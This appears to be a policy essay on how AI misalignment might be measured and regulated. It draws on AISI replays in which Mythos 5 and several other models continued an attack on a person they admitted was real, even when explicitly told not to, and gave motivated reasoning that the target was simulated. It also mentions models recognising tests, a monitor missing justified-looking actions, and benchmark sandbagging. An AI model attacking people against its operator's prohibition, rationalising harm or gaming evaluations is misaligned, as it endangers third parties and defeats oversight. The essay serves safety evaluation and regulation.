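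5. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the additions had no visible effect on what it did. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run, counting preparation as well as attempts. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%).

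This applies the but-for test from injury law to what an agent knows. In these replays, missing information about the target was not a but-for cause of the attack, because the model attacked whether or not it had that information. The absence of a clear prohibition was much closer to a but-for cause, since adding a prohibition prevented most of the attacks. A court could use such a result when deciding whether a more careful operator would have avoided the harm. However, AISI put the prohibition in the summary. Operators usually put such limits in their original instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

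The model's reasoning is also evidence against an honest mistake. When asked whether the target was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the person was simulated and gave reasons that did not support this. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it was probably aimed at finishing the task. That interpretation is plausible, but as they acknowledge, it relies on the model's own text, and they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

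The researchers replayed the same situation with other models. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never continued it, though its written reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers instead asked simply whether the target was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

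In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, yet both often continued the attack in the replays. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because the replays counted preparation. But the replays also began with an attack already under way, so each model was continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had made. Since a model that seldom starts an attack may still finish one, companies that let one agent take over another's work need to know how often a model does each.

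Replays partly make up for the lack of a control group in misalignment tests. Both versions of the situation use the same simulation, so much of the effect of a model suspecting a test should cancel out. It won't cancel completely, because a summary that states 16 times that somebody is real may look like a test. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because the model recognised simulations too often for its results to be trustworthy.

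The difference in misconduct rates between conditions does not determine what rate is acceptable. A model that attacked in 2% of runs both with and without a prohibition would show no difference, and neither would a model that attacked in every run. But when an operator has explicitly prohibited an action, the rate should be close to zero, because nobody can defend the action as a reasonable reading of the instructions.

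### The past rate of AI progress

Thresholds for automated AI research compare progress with a baseline from before the model existed. They address the concern that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, so that progress outruns efforts to understand and control new models. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, three developers each defined the danger by the speed of progress. Anthropic's threshold required double the rate expected without significant AI contributions, and OpenAI's required five times the 2024 rate for several months. Google DeepMind's required progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gave no number.

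Anthropic's and OpenAI's numbers are closer than they look. Doubling the rate for a year produces two years' progress in one, which is a year more than expected. Progress at five times the normal rate for three months produces 15 months' worth in three, which is also a year more than expected. Anterola and colleagues chose the second version as a minimum that all three companies had implicitly accepted, because a model would have to be more capable to produce the same gain in less time. They turned it into a test with three steps:

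1. Measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.
2. Calculate the company's normal rate of improvement over a fixed past period, such as 2024.
3. Divide the latest rate of improvement by the normal one. The company has crossed the threshold if the result is at least 5 over a period of at least three months.

The past period has to be fixed for the same reason as a weapons baseline, since a moving one would absorb each acceleration.

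Anterola and colleagues applied the test to Claude Mythos Preview. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, it rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. The ratio is

43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7

which is well below 5. To reach the threshold, Mythos Preview would have had to gain about 30 points instead of 16. The scores come from a chart and are slightly imprecise, but if each were wrong by one point, the ratio would still be between about 2.1 and 3.4. Using Opus 4.6 as the earlier model gives 3.3, over a period too short for the rule.

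A ratio of 2.7 exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's wording, but that alone would not have crossed its threshold, which also required that automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. The increase might instead have come from buying more computing power or hiring more researchers. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for such causes, but they also argue that faster progress might justify extra precautions whatever its cause, because defences against every other AI risk would have less time to catch up.

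The test is also retrospective, since Mythos Preview's score reflects the help that earlier models gave while Anthropic was developing it. A company could delay a release to make its progress look slower, so Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when staff could first use it.

How much a model speeds up AI research does not measure whether it is misaligned. An obedient model that made its developer's researchers five times as productive might cross the threshold, while a model that deceived its operators every day but sped up nothing would not. A model that deliberately did badly on benchmarks would even make progress look slower. The rate of progress is still worth watching, because faster progress would leave people less time to study each new model for misalignment before the next one arrived.

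### What each comparison could support in law

A reporting duty needs only an event or change serious enough to report to the authorities. A limit on release also needs a threshold above which the model must not be released, and a test that can establish whether the model exceeds it.

| Compared with | Harm scored | What would be too much | Possible legal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the same job | Offences that people also commit | More than employers accept from staff | Limit on use in that job, once somebody has measured the human rate |
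| Earlier versions | Defined misconduct on identical tests | A clear rise | Reporting duty |
| Rival models | Defined misconduct on identical tests | No acceptable level | Reporting duty at most |
| The same model with a clear prohibition | Continuing the forbidden act | More than a rate close to zero | Reporting duty, and a limit that can block a release |
| Past rate of AI progress | Acceleration | Two or five times the earlier rate | Neither, for misalignment |

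A reporting duty could already use comparisons between model versions. A law could require developers to run the same tests on each new model and tell the regulator when a defined kind of misconduct becomes significantly more common. The increase from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 on AISI's scenarios would have triggered such a duty even if Opus 4.8's true rate was several times its measured rate. Developers should not automatically benefit from a lower rate, because the newer model may only be better at recognising tests.

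Replays would suit a duty that begins after an incident, when the regulator needs to know whether better information or clearer instructions would have prevented it. But somebody has to notice the incident first. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed a similar case because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

Replays could also justify blocking a model's release. If a model keeps attacking a stranger after its operator has forbidden it, a regulator has grounds to block the release without knowing how often humans or other models do the same. The regulator would still have to set a maximum rate, and the developer would have to run enough trials to test it, since even zero attacks in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 11%. Passing should not be enough for approval, because the model may have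 recognised the test.

The human baseline is the only one of these comparisons that comes with an accepted level of harm, so it is the best long-term basis for a limit in ordinary jobs such as handling payments or testing security. Each use would need its own limit, because a rate that is tolerable in an agent that drafts invoices might be intolerable in one that runs a power station. There would also need to be a separate cap on how much damage agents could do before anyone intervened, because they act quickly and share errors. Employers have no accepted rate for an agent that copies itself or escapes its developer's control, so the regulator would have to set that limit without one.
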